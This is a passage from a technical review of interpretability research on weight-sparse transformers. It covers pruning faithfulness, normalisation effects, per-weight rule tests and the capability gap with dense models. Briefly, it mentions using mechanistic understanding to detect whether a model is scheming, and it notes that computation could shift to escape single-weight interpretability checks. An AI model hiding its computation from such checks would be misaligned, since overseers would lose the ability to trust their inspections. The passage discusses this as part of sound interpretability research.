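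The 77 circuits are not fully independent either, because Drori searched for good hyperparameters once for each model and task, then used them for all 100 runs. An unlucky choice could have made the second-name rule unusually common. In a related test, freezing the model's normalisation made circuits generalise better in the larger model but worse in a smaller one, so the failure rate evidently depends on the setup.

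Miller and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in circuits from dense models. They tested three published circuits with a more precise method, and two were much less faithful than originally reported, including Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit. Unfaithful circuits therefore also occur without weight-sparse training.

Drori likewise concludes that the pruning algorithm is at fault, and that the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. This is a fair reading of the four tests, but the reliability of pruning is hard to separate completely from the promise of sparse training, because the main evidence that sparse models are easier to interpret is that pruning finds smaller circuits in them. If some of those circuits are spurious, the size comparison may be misleading too.

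Sparse models may offer more opportunities for spurious circuits because they are wider. In Drori's experiments, the pruning search had 8 to 32 times as many nodes to choose from in the sparse models as in the dense one. But each node in a sparse model affects fewer others, which may make spurious circuits rarer. To settle the question, Drori proposes changing the pruning algorithm to produce faithful circuits and then checking whether those from sparse models are still smaller.

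More broadly, Drori advises against judging interpretability methods only by how small a circuit they find at a given loss. Attribution graphs, which trace how learned features influence one another on a particular prompt, might do better because their pruning doesn't directly minimise the task loss. But they can be unfaithful for other reasons. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the networks that supply the features for some of these graphs. In a toy model with a known mechanism, such networks could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same behaviour.

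The researcher who reported opposite results for zero ablation called Drori's evidence on attention patterns and changing nodes "very crisp" and was enthusiastic about more work on measuring faithfulness. For the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues kept the wording of the 2025 abstract, in which they say they validate their circuits "with considerable rigor". The abstract does not address Drori's findings.

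## What computation can lie outside the circuit diagram?

A pruned model runs operations that its circuit diagram doesn't show, although OpenAI writes of the string circuit that "the exact connections shown above are sufficient to perform the task". The model still normalises the residual stream, adds a table of token statistics to the logits, and replaces every pruned node with a constant. The counts of nodes and edges exclude these operations, as well as working parts of the bracket circuit that the researchers removed by hand.

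A component left out of the circuit can do part of the task if its contribution differs between the two prompts in a pair, which have different right answers. If it contributes the same amount on both, its output carries no information about which prompt the model was given, though it may strengthen a weak signal or move a threshold.

### The residual stream

Pruning can remove any layer's read from or write to a channel of the residual stream, but the stream itself has no nodes. Its values are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured its sparsity by kurtosis rather than by counting zeros. Kurtosis is high when most values are near zero and a few are very large, and it rose as they made the weights sparser.

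The residual stream only adds, but it creates connections that the edge count leaves out. When a layer writes to a channel, every later layer that reads that channel receives the result, with no weight in between. The string circuit's nine weights are just enough for the mechanism as described: two into the quote neurons, four out of them, and three in the attention head. The count therefore doesn't include the links between the MLP layer's writes and the attention head's reads.

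These links leave little computation outside the diagram, because both ends are nodes. If pruning removes a write, later layers receive a constant in place of its signal. Weight sparsity also limits the number of links. If two components each connect to 20 of 2,048 channels at random, they share 20 × 20/2,048 ≈ 0.2 channels on average, so most pairs share none, whereas two components in a dense model share nearly all channels.

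Gao and colleagues list no masks on the token embedding or between the last layer and the unembedding, so the current token's embedding can travel along the residual stream to the logits without passing through any node. Apart from normalisation, this path depends only on the last token of the prompt.

### The bigram table

The dense table added to the logits also depends only on the current token. It has a row for each possible current token and a column for each possible next token, and the model adds the current token's row to the logits. Gao and colleagues included the table so that the sparse weights would not have to memorise which tokens usually follow which. They considered a dense component acceptable here because its meaning is simple.

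With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has 2,048 × 2,048 = 4,194,304 entries. The models in the main size comparison have between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights. The lowest figure is less than a quarter of the table's size, so L0 evidently excludes the table. The table isn't part of any circuit either, and pruning never removes it. Gao and colleagues report that it lowers the pretraining loss, but they show the size of the improvement only in a plot.

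The table can't do a task in which both prompts end in the same token. In the string task, let c be the amount by which the table raises the logit for `")` relative to `')`. The last token is the same in both prompts, so c is too. The table therefore adds c to the margin on the double-quote prompt and subtracts c from the margin on the single-quote prompt. If nothing else contributed, the average loss over the pair would be

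½ [ln(1 + e^(−c)) + ln(1 + e^c)].

This loss is lowest at c = 0, where it equals 0.693, the same as for an even guess. At c = 2, it is 1.13. The table can favour one answer overall, but it can't improve on chance.

The argument fails if the two prompts end in different tokens. One of the 20 tasks is to predict whether a colon comes next, which depends on whether the statement is `else` or `elif`. If the prompts end in those words, the table could do the whole task by itself, and so could the path from the embedding to the logits. A very small circuit for that task would then be weak evidence of how compact the model's other computation is.

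The table can also contribute more when the loss covers the whole vocabulary, as in Drori's pronoun task. A table of likely next words could help rule out words that aren't pronouns, even though it can't identify the right pronoun.

Drori's sparse models may have another dense component, the output head (or unembedding). Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe it as dense, whereas Gao and colleagues make theirs sparse along with the other weight matrices. In a dense head, every residual channel has a weight to every word. If the description is right, this may have made it easier for pruning to connect a gender signal to "is" and "when" in the nonsense task. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so the head's weights would not have added to it.

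### Normalisation

The model rescales the residual stream before each layer and again before the unembedding. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which divides every channel by the root mean square of all the channels:

yᵢ = xᵢ / r, where r = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)/d).

Here xᵢ is the value of channel i, and d is the number of channels. Every channel contributes to r, so changing any channel alters what every component reads. Gao and colleagues draw a normalisation step in the string circuit's diagram, but the 12 nodes do not include it.

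Removing nodes usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever is left. Suppose a model has 100 channels. One has a value of 1 and favours the right answer, while each of the other 99 is either 2 or −2. The divisor r is 1.99, and the unembedding receives 0.50 from the useful channel. If pruning shrinks the other 99 to a magnitude of 0.2, r falls to 0.22 and the unembedding receives 4.49. If the margin equals this received value, the loss falls from 0.47 to 0.01, and the circuit comfortably meets the target even though the useful channel still has a value of 1.

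Drori suspected that pruning exploits this effect. The intact model might have many nodes that each push slightly towards the right answer. A circuit with only a few of them would normally push too weakly, but normalisation could make up for the missing ones. Consistent with this, Drori found that the residual stream after the last layer had a smaller root mean square in pruned models than in the original.

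To test the idea, Drori froze the scales by running the original model on each batch of prompts, saving the value of r at each normalisation step, and using the saved values when running the pruned model. The circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. So the small circuits in the other experiments depended partly on amplification that the intact model doesn't provide.

Drori then returned to the indirect-object task, where many circuits had learned to rely on the wrong name. On prompts where both people had the same gender, circuits pruned with frozen scales did better in the model with 3,072 channels but, to Drori's surprise, worse in the model with 1,024. Drori still thinks freezing the scales is the right approach in principle, but concludes that it doesn't fully solve the problem of unfaithful circuits.

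The mixed result makes sense if amplification and the choice of rule are separate problems. Freezing the scales means the circuit must contain enough nodes to produce a strong signal, but it doesn't determine whether those nodes follow the first name or the second, because both rules fit the pruning prompts.

Frozen scales also have a drawback, because the saved r comes from the whole model on the same prompt and may contain information that the circuit doesn't compute. For example, if the stream were larger inside double-quoted strings than inside single-quoted ones, r would differ between the two, and a neuron with a suitable bias could detect the difference. r is only one positive number per token at each normalisation step, but the circuit would receive it without needing any nodes.

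The problem may be less severe in the OpenAI circuits, because Gao and colleagues replaced ablated nodes with their mean values, while Drori set them to zero. A node's mean square equals the square of its mean plus its variance. Mean ablation removes only the variance, so it tends to shrink the stream less. But it helps little when a node's positive and negative values average out to about zero, like those of the ±2 channels in the example. Nobody has reported the frozen-scale experiment on the OpenAI circuits.

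Activation sparsity creates a similar dependence between channels, because AbsTopK keeps only the largest values by magnitude. With 2,048 channels, it keeps 512, so a value that ranks 600th becomes zero. If pruning shrinks 100 of the larger values enough to fall below it, it rises to about 500th and is kept. A circuit could therefore use a signal that is absent in the intact model. Freezing the scales wouldn't prevent this, since dividing every channel by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

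### Constants left by mean ablation

A node outside the circuit keeps sending its average activation to the nodes inside it. If C is the set of inputs that pruning keeps, a neuron in the circuit computes

Σ (j in C) wⱼxⱼ + [b + Σ (j not in C) wⱼx̄ⱼ],

where b is the neuron's own bias and x̄ⱼ is the average of a dropped input. The part in square brackets is the same for every prompt. It works as a new bias, which affects how strong the kept inputs have to be before the neuron responds.

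The new bias is the same for every prompt, but it may replace an input whose contribution varied. Suppose a dropped input contributes −3 inside code comments and 0 elsewhere, and a third of all tokens are in comments. Its average contribution is −1, so the circuit adds a constant −1 where the intact model makes the neuron less active only in comments. If none of the task prompts contain comments, the circuit may still look adequate.

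Weight sparsity limits how many constants can reach a node directly. The four main components of the string circuit have 32 edges that the circuit doesn't use, so at most 32 weights can deliver constants to them. Other layers may also add constants to the channels these components read. In a dense model with 2,048 channels, a single neuron can receive a constant from nearly every channel.

The texts used for averaging also affect what a constant contains. Yan and colleagues average over examples of the task, so their constants can supply information about the task that Gao and colleagues mostly remove by averaging over pretraining text.

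These free constants don't seem to explain why circuits are small. With zero ablation, a circuit must include a node for any constant that the model's own biases don't supply. In Drori's pronoun circuit, for example, the MLP outputs in layer 1 receive nothing from earlier nodes in the circuit, so they have the same value on every prompt. Yet Drori's circuits were usually much smaller with zero ablation than with mean ablation. With mean ablation, a circuit may often need extra nodes to counteract the averages. The averages also keep the residual stream larger, so normalisation can't amplify a weak signal as much.

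Some constants are part of the model's normal operation. The string circuit's query is nearly constant, and the bracket circuit depends on an attention sink to set its threshold. A sink is one learned number per attention head, and it is neither a node nor an edge as Gao and colleagues define them. Predicting when the bracket circuit switches from `]` to `]]` therefore requires the sink's value as well as the connections in the diagram.

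### Rescaling the logits

Gao and colleagues found that their pruned models were often "quite uncalibrated", meaning that the predicted probabilities did not match how often the models were right. So after pruning, the researchers fit a scale and a shift to the final logits, using 16 steps of a standard optimiser. A shift equal for every token cancels in the softmax, so the shift matters only if it differs between the two answers.

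The correction can turn a failing circuit into a passing one. Suppose a circuit's logit for `")` exceeds its logit for `')` by 5 on double-quote prompts and by 3 on single-quote prompts. It always chooses the double quote:

| Correction | Difference on double-quote prompts | Difference on single-quote prompts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1.53 |
| Subtract 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 |
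| Subtract 4, then multiply by 3 | 3 | −3 | 0.05 |

The circuit distinguished the prompts before the correction, because the difference was larger for double quotes. The correction set the threshold and the confidence, but it could not have created the distinction, because it applies the same scale and shift to every prompt. If the two differences had both been 4, no scale or shift could have brought the average loss below 0.693.

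The fitted scale, like the final normalisation, can multiply a small margin until it is large enough to meet the target. Freezing the normalisation while still fitting a scale could therefore still let a circuit with too few helpful nodes pass. A stricter test would use the original model's scale and biases throughout, though some circuits might then fail only because they are badly calibrated.

It's hard to say how much the correction contributes to the published results. OpenAI's documentation for the released models lists circuits from two pruning runs, one labelled as using logit scaling and the other a run of the published algorithm without that label. But the first run used 256 tuning attempts and batches of 32, while the second used 768 attempts and batches of 64, so a difference in circuit size could come from these search settings instead of the scaling.

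### Parts removed by hand

Gao and colleagues simplified the bracket circuit by removing attention channels and neurons by hand, which left out 1,217 of the 1,500 edges they counted, or about 81%. The task may not use all of these edges, but a person would have to examine them to check the simplification from the weights alone.

The attention channels are in layer 3, which largely duplicates layer 2's nesting-depth signal. The neurons are in the final MLP layer, which uses channel 1079, which is positive in nested lists, to compute the logits. Gao and colleagues replaced this layer too, by rescaling an earlier signal. They regard this rescaling as equivalent to the scale and shift that the pruning algorithm fits to the logits.

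They tested the final MLP layer in the same way as layer 3, by comparing a linear substitute with zero over the pretraining distribution:

| Part | Increase with zero (nats per token) | Increase with linear substitute | Share of the benefit preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3's write to channel 1249 | 0.004 | 0.0007 | 82% |
| Outputs of the final MLP layer | 0.000269 | 0.000058 | 78% |

The final MLP layer, like layer 3, does little that a linear function can't do, even though its neurons are nonlinear.

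The remainder could still matter for the task. An increase of 0.0007 nats is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with closing a list. If the model had to choose between `]` and `]]` at one token in a thousand, and all of the increase occurred there, the loss at those tokens would rise by 0.7 nats, which is as much as the loss from guessing between the two. This is an extreme case, and there is evidence against it, since Gao and colleagues found that the two layers' signals were also highly correlated on the bracket prompts. Reporting the task loss with the linear substitute in place would show directly how much the remainder matters.

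A redundant part can also matter when another part fails. If someone ablated the head in layer 2, the head in layer 3 that repeats its calculation might continue to count brackets. The simplified diagram explains how the model arrives at its answer, but it would predict, perhaps wrongly, that the ablated model could no longer count.

The simplification affects this diagram and not the 16-fold comparison between sparse and dense models, which uses circuits from the automatic algorithm.

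### Which of these could do part of the task?

The scale and shift, the ablation constants and the attention sinks are the same on every prompt, so they can determine whether a circuit meets its target but cannot provide the information that distinguishes one prompt from another. The bigram table and the direct path from the embedding can provide that information only when the prompts end in different tokens.

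Normalisation and the parts removed by hand can depend on the rest of the prompt. Those parts were removed from one circuit, and the linear substitutes account for about four fifths of their measured benefit. Normalisation is the greater concern because it affects every circuit and, as Drori's experiment shows, can make circuits look much smaller than they otherwise would.

Normalisation could affect some of the three circuits more than others. The string circuit's answer depends on whether the attention head's output is positive or negative, and normalisation can't change that sign because it divides by a positive number. It could still affect how strongly the head attends to the opening quote. The bracket circuit compares the size of the nesting-depth signal with a fixed threshold, so a change in scale could change its answer from `]` to `]]`. The variable-type circuit matches a query with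 a key, and both depend on the scale of the residual stream, but its channels are too poorly understood to say how much that matters.

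## How much of the model can be explained beyond the chosen tasks?

Even a complete circuit for closing strings would explain only a small part of what the model does. Gao and colleagues wrote their 20 tasks to be simple and interpreted three circuits that looked simple, so we can infer little from their success about how understandable the rest of the model is.

A task circuit can also show only some of what its parts do. The string circuit uses one input weight for each of its two quote-detecting neurons, but the neurons have at least seven input weights in total. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that some of these weights matter in dictionary entries, lists of quoted items and docstrings (quoted descriptions at the top of functions). The quotation task includes none of these cases because it covers only quotation marks that follow an opening bracket.

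A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether a model might have a good explanation for each kind of input but no explanation that holds for all of them. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reported testing this for single weights by looking for one short rule that would predict, across the whole training distribution, when a given weight matters.

### Finding a rule for one weight

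The procedure has four steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and run the original and altered models on the same text. At each token, measure how much their predictions differ, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.
2. Keep the most affected tokens, which together account for 90% of the total difference.
3. Show these tokens to a language model, with up to eight tokens of context on either side, and ask it for a short Python function that returns true where the weight matters. Collect 100 such functions.
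4. Score each function and keep the best.

To score a rule, the researchers switch the weight off everywhere except at the tokens where the rule is true, and measure the loss. They then do the reverse. This gives two quantities:

recovery = 1 − (L(rule) − L(full)) / (L(none) − L(full))

inverse = 1 − (L(rest) − L(full)) / (L(none) − L(full)).

L(full) is the intact model's loss, and L(none) is the loss with the weight set to zero everywhere. L(rule) is the loss with the weight active only where the rule is true, and L(rest) is the loss with it active only where the rule is false. A perfect rule has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0.

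The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call a weight interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true on at most half of all tokens. The second condition is needed because a rule that is always true would get a perfect score.

That condition is the main one that excludes vague rules. If the weight's effects at different tokens don't influence one another, recovery and inverse must add up to 1, and they nearly do in the published examples. The inverse then adds little information beyond the recovery. A rule that picked half the tokens at random would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.75 is hard to reach by luck. But a rule could still cover half the text and pass by capturing three quarters of the weight's effect.

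### The "import/from" weight

One weight in the OpenAI model connects residual channel 690 to neuron 1203 in a late MLP layer. Setting it to zero raises the loss by 0.00042 nats per token. The best rule is that the current token, ignoring spaces, is `import` or `from`, the two words that Python uses to load code from other files.

The rule has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. If we take the intact model's loss to be exactly 2.34, which is about what it was on the test text, the four losses are:

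| Where the weight is active | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 2.34000 |
| Nowhere | 2.34042 |
| Only at `import` and `from` | 2.34000 |
| Everywhere except `import` and `from` | 2.34042 |

The effect looks tiny because it is an average over all tokens. If one token in a hundred were `import` or `from`, the loss at those tokens would rise by 0.042 nats.

We now know when this weight matters, but not what it does. It might help the model predict the names of common modules or stop it from predicting something that can't follow `import`. To find out, we would have to look at what neuron 1203 writes and which later components read it.

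Rules for single weights can also show distinctions that a label for the whole neuron would leave out. Another neuron in the same model responds mostly to numbers, so a natural label would be "digits". The rules for its nine nonzero input weights separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases.

### Results for four models

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the test to random samples of nonzero MLP weights from four models. The two sparse models were OpenAI's Python model and one of Drori's story models. The other two were Drori's dense story model and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text.

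A rule can fit accidental features of the text that the language model saw when writing it, so the researchers also scored each rule on new text from the same source. They counted interpretable weights in three ways:

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
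| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

For the strict count, a weight's average score over ten new samples had to pass the threshold and be reliably higher than the score of an uninterpretable weight. These requirements removed most of the dense models' apparent successes. Stable differences between weights accounted for 85–90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models but 47% in Pythia-70m, where about half the variation came from the choice of text.

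Published figures for this study differ because they are based on different counts. The workshop abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), gives the results for one new sample, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The full paper emphasises the strict count, but its abstract gives a third range, 12–31%, which doesn't match any of the three columns.

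The strict test may not account for the whole drop from 35% to 15% in the OpenAI model, because the two figures may come from different sets of weights. The paper reports standard errors of 3.9 and 1.7 percentage points. If these are ordinary sampling errors, the first figure comes from about 150 weights and the second from about 440.

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they were trained on the same stories. On the strict count, the sparse model's share of interpretable weights was about six times the dense model's. Sparse models also had a higher share among weights with effects of similar size, so the smaller effect of each weight in a dense model doesn't fully explain the difference.

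The ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages. It stayed the same when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim changed the threshold, the number of candidate rules or the language model that wrote them. But changing the language model shifted some rates by up to 30 percentage points, and stronger language models found more rules. The main results used Gemini 3 Flash, so a stronger one might raise the 15% considerably.

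### Is 15% too low or too high?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe their figures as a lower bound on what their method could find, because some weights may have simple roles that their rules can't express. The rules depend on nearby tokens, and most depend only on whether the current token is in a list. None tracks state across the prompt, such as whether a string is still open.

The score for one weight in the string circuit depended heavily on how many tokens the rule could use. This weight makes the model less likely to predict a closing quote while the string is still going. When the rule could use only the current token, the best score was −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the rule could also look back eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. A weight that depended on something fifty tokens earlier would still fail, even if a person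 could describe its role in a sentence.

The test text may also have lowered the rate for the OpenAI model. Its training data isn't public, so the researchers used a collection of ordinary Python code. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, had trouble with such collections when building pages on the same model for Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting language models. Existing Python datasets contained comments, names and strings with words the model had never learned, and the neurons' strongest activations on them made no sense. They got clearer results after simplifying the code.

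In other respects, 15% may be too high. A rule can pass while missing a quarter of a weight's effect, and it predicts only when the weight matters. The percentages also exclude attention weights, which help determine how information moves between tokens. Rules based on nearby tokens might work less well for those weights.

Counting interpretable weights doesn't measure how much of the computation we understand, because weights with larger effects were more often interpretable. Among weights that changed the loss by at least 0.0001 nats per token, about a quarter passed the strict test in the sparse models. The interpretable weights may therefore account for a larger share of the model's performance than of its weights.

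Weights with small individual effects can matter together. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied a neuron in Drori's sparse model that responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered". They analysed the 20 strongest of its 86 nonzero input weights and left out the other 66, whose individual effects were too small to measure.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) shows how weak connections can add up. The researchers rewrote a dense one-layer model with 2.9 million weights as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. Removing the least effective 70% of these connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, but removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The extra 15% is about 50 million connections, which account for about two billionths of a nat each on average. The per-weight study treats anything below a millionth of a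 nat as noise. The two kinds of connection aren't directly comparable, but a test that removes one connection at a time can miss a large combined effect.

Averaging the loss over all text can also make a weight seem much less important than it is. According to the same work, a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Suppose a weight's effects on some tokens lower the average loss by 0.0005 nats per token, while its effects on others raise it by 0.0004. Setting the weight to zero would then raise the average loss by only 0.0001.

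Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the vast majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, because they count the zeros as trivially explained. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and 15% of the rest have rules, 99.15% of its weights count as explained. The figure would be 99% even if nobody understood any of the nonzero weights. The zeros make the model easier to study, because each one rules out a direct connection, but the share of nonzero weights that have rules is a better measure of how much remains to be explained.

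### Randomly chosen nodes

Gao and colleagues briefly checked a random sample of nodes after removing dead ones. Each node was a layer's read of a residual channel, and they displayed code on which it had high or low activations. They describe random nodes as "somewhat interpretable" but give no score, and they add that their models probably don't represent very complex concepts.

They also suspect that their minimum of four nonzero weights per neuron made random nodes look worse by keeping some useless neurons alive. If so, some of what they can't interpret may be useless to the model, and a random sample would overstate how much important computation is unexplained.

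In December 2025, Leo Gao wrote more directly in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that random neurons and connections are "generally not nearly as interpretable as the ones in the specific circuits". This is consistent with the earlier remark, since a node can be somewhat interpretable but still much less interpretable than the quote detectors.

The per-weight study supports Gao's comparison, though on very few weights. It reports scores for seven input weights of the two quote-detecting neurons. Five scored above 0.9, although one had too small an effect to measure reliably, and the other two scored 0.34 and 0.00. The pass rate is therefore about 70%, compared with 37% for random weights in the same model on the original text. Weights around a well-understood circuit seem easier to explain than most, but some still have no adequate rule.

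Automatic labels now cover much more of the model. Lin and colleagues worked with OpenAI to label every MLP neuron and every residual channel at each layer of the Python model. A general-purpose labelling program had produced descriptions such as "snippets of code", so they wrote one for Python that gives more specific labels. They warn that the work is not fully validated. One example node has its strongest positive activations on the keyword `for` and its strongest negative ones on the function `sorted`, so it needs two labels. Labelling every node helps researchers navigate the model, but each label is a hypothesis until someone tests it on new text or by ablation.

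### Ruling out hidden structure

Gao's essay defends the goal of understanding neural networks completely. Shortly before, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) had announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. Gao argues that understanding a model's mechanism can distinguish between hypotheses that its behaviour alone can't, such as whether or not it is scheming. Gao also argues that if researchers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working on future systems.

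One commenter replied that complete understanding is probably impossible, and considered three versions of the goal.

In the first, a person understands the model well enough to answer any question about it. The commenter objects that AI systems absorb much of the world's detail, and nobody can hold all of that in their head.

In the second, the person needs to answer only one question at a time and can look up the relevant details. But to be certain of the answer, even to a narrow question, they would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it.

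For example, suppose we want to know whether the Python model ever closes a double-quoted string with a single quote. The string circuit explains how the model usually gets this right. To show that it never makes this mistake, we would also have to show that no other part of the model can outweigh the circuit, even on unusual inputs. If the model had a million nonzero weights and we had rules for 15% of them, 850,000 would still be unexplained. The other 150,000 could also contribute to a mistake, because their rules hold only approximately and only on text like the training data.

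In the third version, the person accepts good but imperfect arguments instead of certainty. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but now thinks it is hard in practice because of self-repair, such as Wang and colleagues' backup heads, and negative heads, which push against the right answer. The commenter also asks why anyone would still call this version ambitious, but likes most of the research in this area and wants it to continue, partly because it may carry over better to very different AI systems.

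The commenter is right about certainty, but Gao's case doesn't depend on it. Gao accepts that nobody has a perfect definition of full understanding, but argues that researchers can make progress without one, much as they have made AI systems more capable without agreeing on a definition of general intelligence. They can test whether explanations of a model's features predict its activations well enough to replace them, and whether its circuits pass causal scrubbing or a stricter test. When a measure proves flawed, they can replace it with a better one. Gao sees the main obstacle as social, because a result that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed a weaker test. Gao therefore asks the field to give more credit for rigour.

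The per-weight study fits this approach because it gives a score for randomly chosen parts of a model, and that score is far from its maximum. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that researchers could use the score to compare architectures, or even train models to increase it. Gao hopes that improving good measures step by step could lead to a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

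Training a model on the measure would carry a risk similar to the one Drori found in pruning, where a good score did not guarantee a faithful circuit. A model trained to have interpretable single weights could move its harder computation into combinations of weights that each have little effect alone. The score would rise, but a test that ablates one weight at a time would not detect the computation that had moved.

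## What do small sparse models leave out of what dense models compute?

So far, the omissions discussed have been things a sparse model does that its circuit leaves out. Even if every circuit were complete, it could still miss some of what dense models compute. The language models that people use are dense and far more capable than any weight-sparse model. They may have abilities that sparse models lack, or do the same things in a different way.

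Performance tests can show that a model lacks an ability. But two models can give the same answer through different mechanisms, and to detect that, researchers have to compare what happens inside them.

### The capability gap

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. They would like to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, but they think it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

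Much of the computation goes to processing zeros. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units. A block can have up to 128 × 256 entries. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero and their positions are random, a block of that size contains about 33 nonzero weights, so the chip can almost never skip a block. Gao and colleagues found that the general-purpose units were faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

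Training also takes extra compute because it starts with a dense network and computes a gradient for every weight, including those at zero. Gao and colleagues expect better optimisation and software to narrow the efficiency gap with dense models, but argue that even purpose-built chips couldn't close it. Such a chip would have to route each weight separately, and the wiring would take up space that a dense design can use for arithmetic.

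Besides the obstacle of computation, Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training longer lowers the pretraining loss but generally enlarges the circuits.

Pruning uses the same target loss each time, so a stricter accuracy requirement doesn't explain the larger circuits. A model with a fixed number of nonzero weights may have to use each part for more purposes as it learns more, which would spread each task over more parts. If so, the small circuits found so far may partly reflect how little the models have learned, and circuits in a more capable sparse model could be harder to read.

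### Larger sparse models since 2025

Researchers have since trained larger sparse models, but under easier conditions. Sheng and Fu's proof-writing models have about 416 million weights each. In the sparsest, 90% of the weights are zero, leaving about 42 million nonzero. The model in their main circuit comparison is 75% zeros and has about 104 million nonzero weights, more than Gao and colleagues' models had, but each of its neurons reads from about 500 of the 2,048 residual channels. The models also learned only short formal proofs with a fixed set of rules, so they don't show that a sparse model of this size could handle general text or code and stay interpretable.

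Other forms of sparsity scale more easily. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) finetuned existing dense models to use fewer attention connections between tokens. A model with 7 billion weights kept only 0.44% of these connections, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Korznikov and colleagues limited the number of active neurons. They estimate that cutting the active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 without raising the loss requires an MLP layer only about 2.3 times as wide. But both kinds of model still have dense weights, so a neuron can have thousands of connections.

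None of these models combines very sparse weights with the capability of a large dense model. Any ability that appears only in more capable models is therefore missing from the sparse models themselves, and better pruning could not recover it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists scalability among the field's open problems.

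### Losses on individual tokens

Gao and colleagues offer one piece of preliminary evidence on whether sparse and dense models work in the same way when they share an ability. They measured the loss of both kinds of model on individual tokens and found a strong correlation, so tokens that were hard for one were usually hard for the other. The correlation was about as strong as the one between two dense models trained from different random seeds.

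This makes it unlikely that the sparse models reach their average loss by predicting a very different set of tokens well. But it is weak evidence that they use the same mechanisms, because how hard a token is to predict depends largely on the text. In Python, `np` is easy for any competent model to predict after `import numpy as`, while the name of a new function is hard to predict after `def`.

Suppose each model's loss on a token is the sum of a difficulty that all models share and a part specific to that model. If the shared part has a variance of 9 and each specific part has a variance of 1, any two models' losses will have a correlation of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, even if their specific parts are unrelated. We could remove much of the shared part by subtracting the average loss of many other models on each token. A correlation between the remaining losses would be better evidence that the two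 models are similar.

Even if a sparse model and a dense model had identical losses, they could compute different things. The loss depends only on the probability a model gives the right token. If both give that token 10%, one might strongly expect a closing bracket while the other expects a comma. They can also give the right answer by different methods, such as counting brackets or recognising a familiar line of code.

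The comparison between seeds has a similar limitation. Sparse and dense models differ about as much as two dense models do in which tokens they predict poorly. This would imply that sparse and dense models share a mechanism only if we already knew that the two dense models did.

The dilution attack's success on dense models is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that both models share an unusual failure. But even an unusual shared failure can have more than one cause.

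Models with similar average loss can also differ on individual tasks. Yan and colleagues compared two sparse versions of GPT-2 Small with about 27 million nonzero weights each. They trained one from scratch and made the other by factorising the dense model's weight matrices and finetuning the result. The losses were 3.45 and 3.44, but on two of four tasks, ablating the selected circuit did little or no harm to the model trained from scratch but harmed the factorised one. The model trained from scratch may have been poor at those tasks even before ablation, or the selection method may have missed the parts the model used.

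### Comparing the mechanisms directly

Draye and colleagues trained small models to add two-digit numbers, with and without a penalty on attention connections. Both kinds of model got the sum right, but they used different mechanisms. The ordinary model spread information about each digit across all the tokens, while the penalised one used a few connections that a person could follow.

They also compared circuits in real language models. Each sparse model started as a copy of the dense one, and training encouraged it to keep the same predictions, but its circuits needed as few as a quarter of the attention heads and a hundredth of the connections between components. The finetuning may have reorganised some of the computation, or it may only have removed connections the dense model didn't need. Gao and colleagues' main models are even less likely to match a particular dense model, because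 they start from random weights.

On proofs that both could complete, Sheng and Fu's dense and 75% sparse models shared the equivalent of about 2.8 of their ten highest-scoring groups of connections, close to the 2.7 expected by chance. At other levels of sparsity, the overlap was above chance.

Two models with low overlap can still use the same algorithm, because they may perform the same step in different layers or divide it among different components. In one of Sheng and Fu's examples, the dense and sparse models followed the same broad path but used different components along it. Attention selected an earlier token and copied information from it, and later MLP layers used this information to raise the scores of the right proof step. Someone who understood the sparse model would have a reasonable idea of which steps to look for in the dense one, but wouldn't know which components perform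 them.

### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues tried to make the correspondence between dense and sparse models explicit. They trained a sparse model to match an existing dense model layer by layer, along with bridges that translate between the two.

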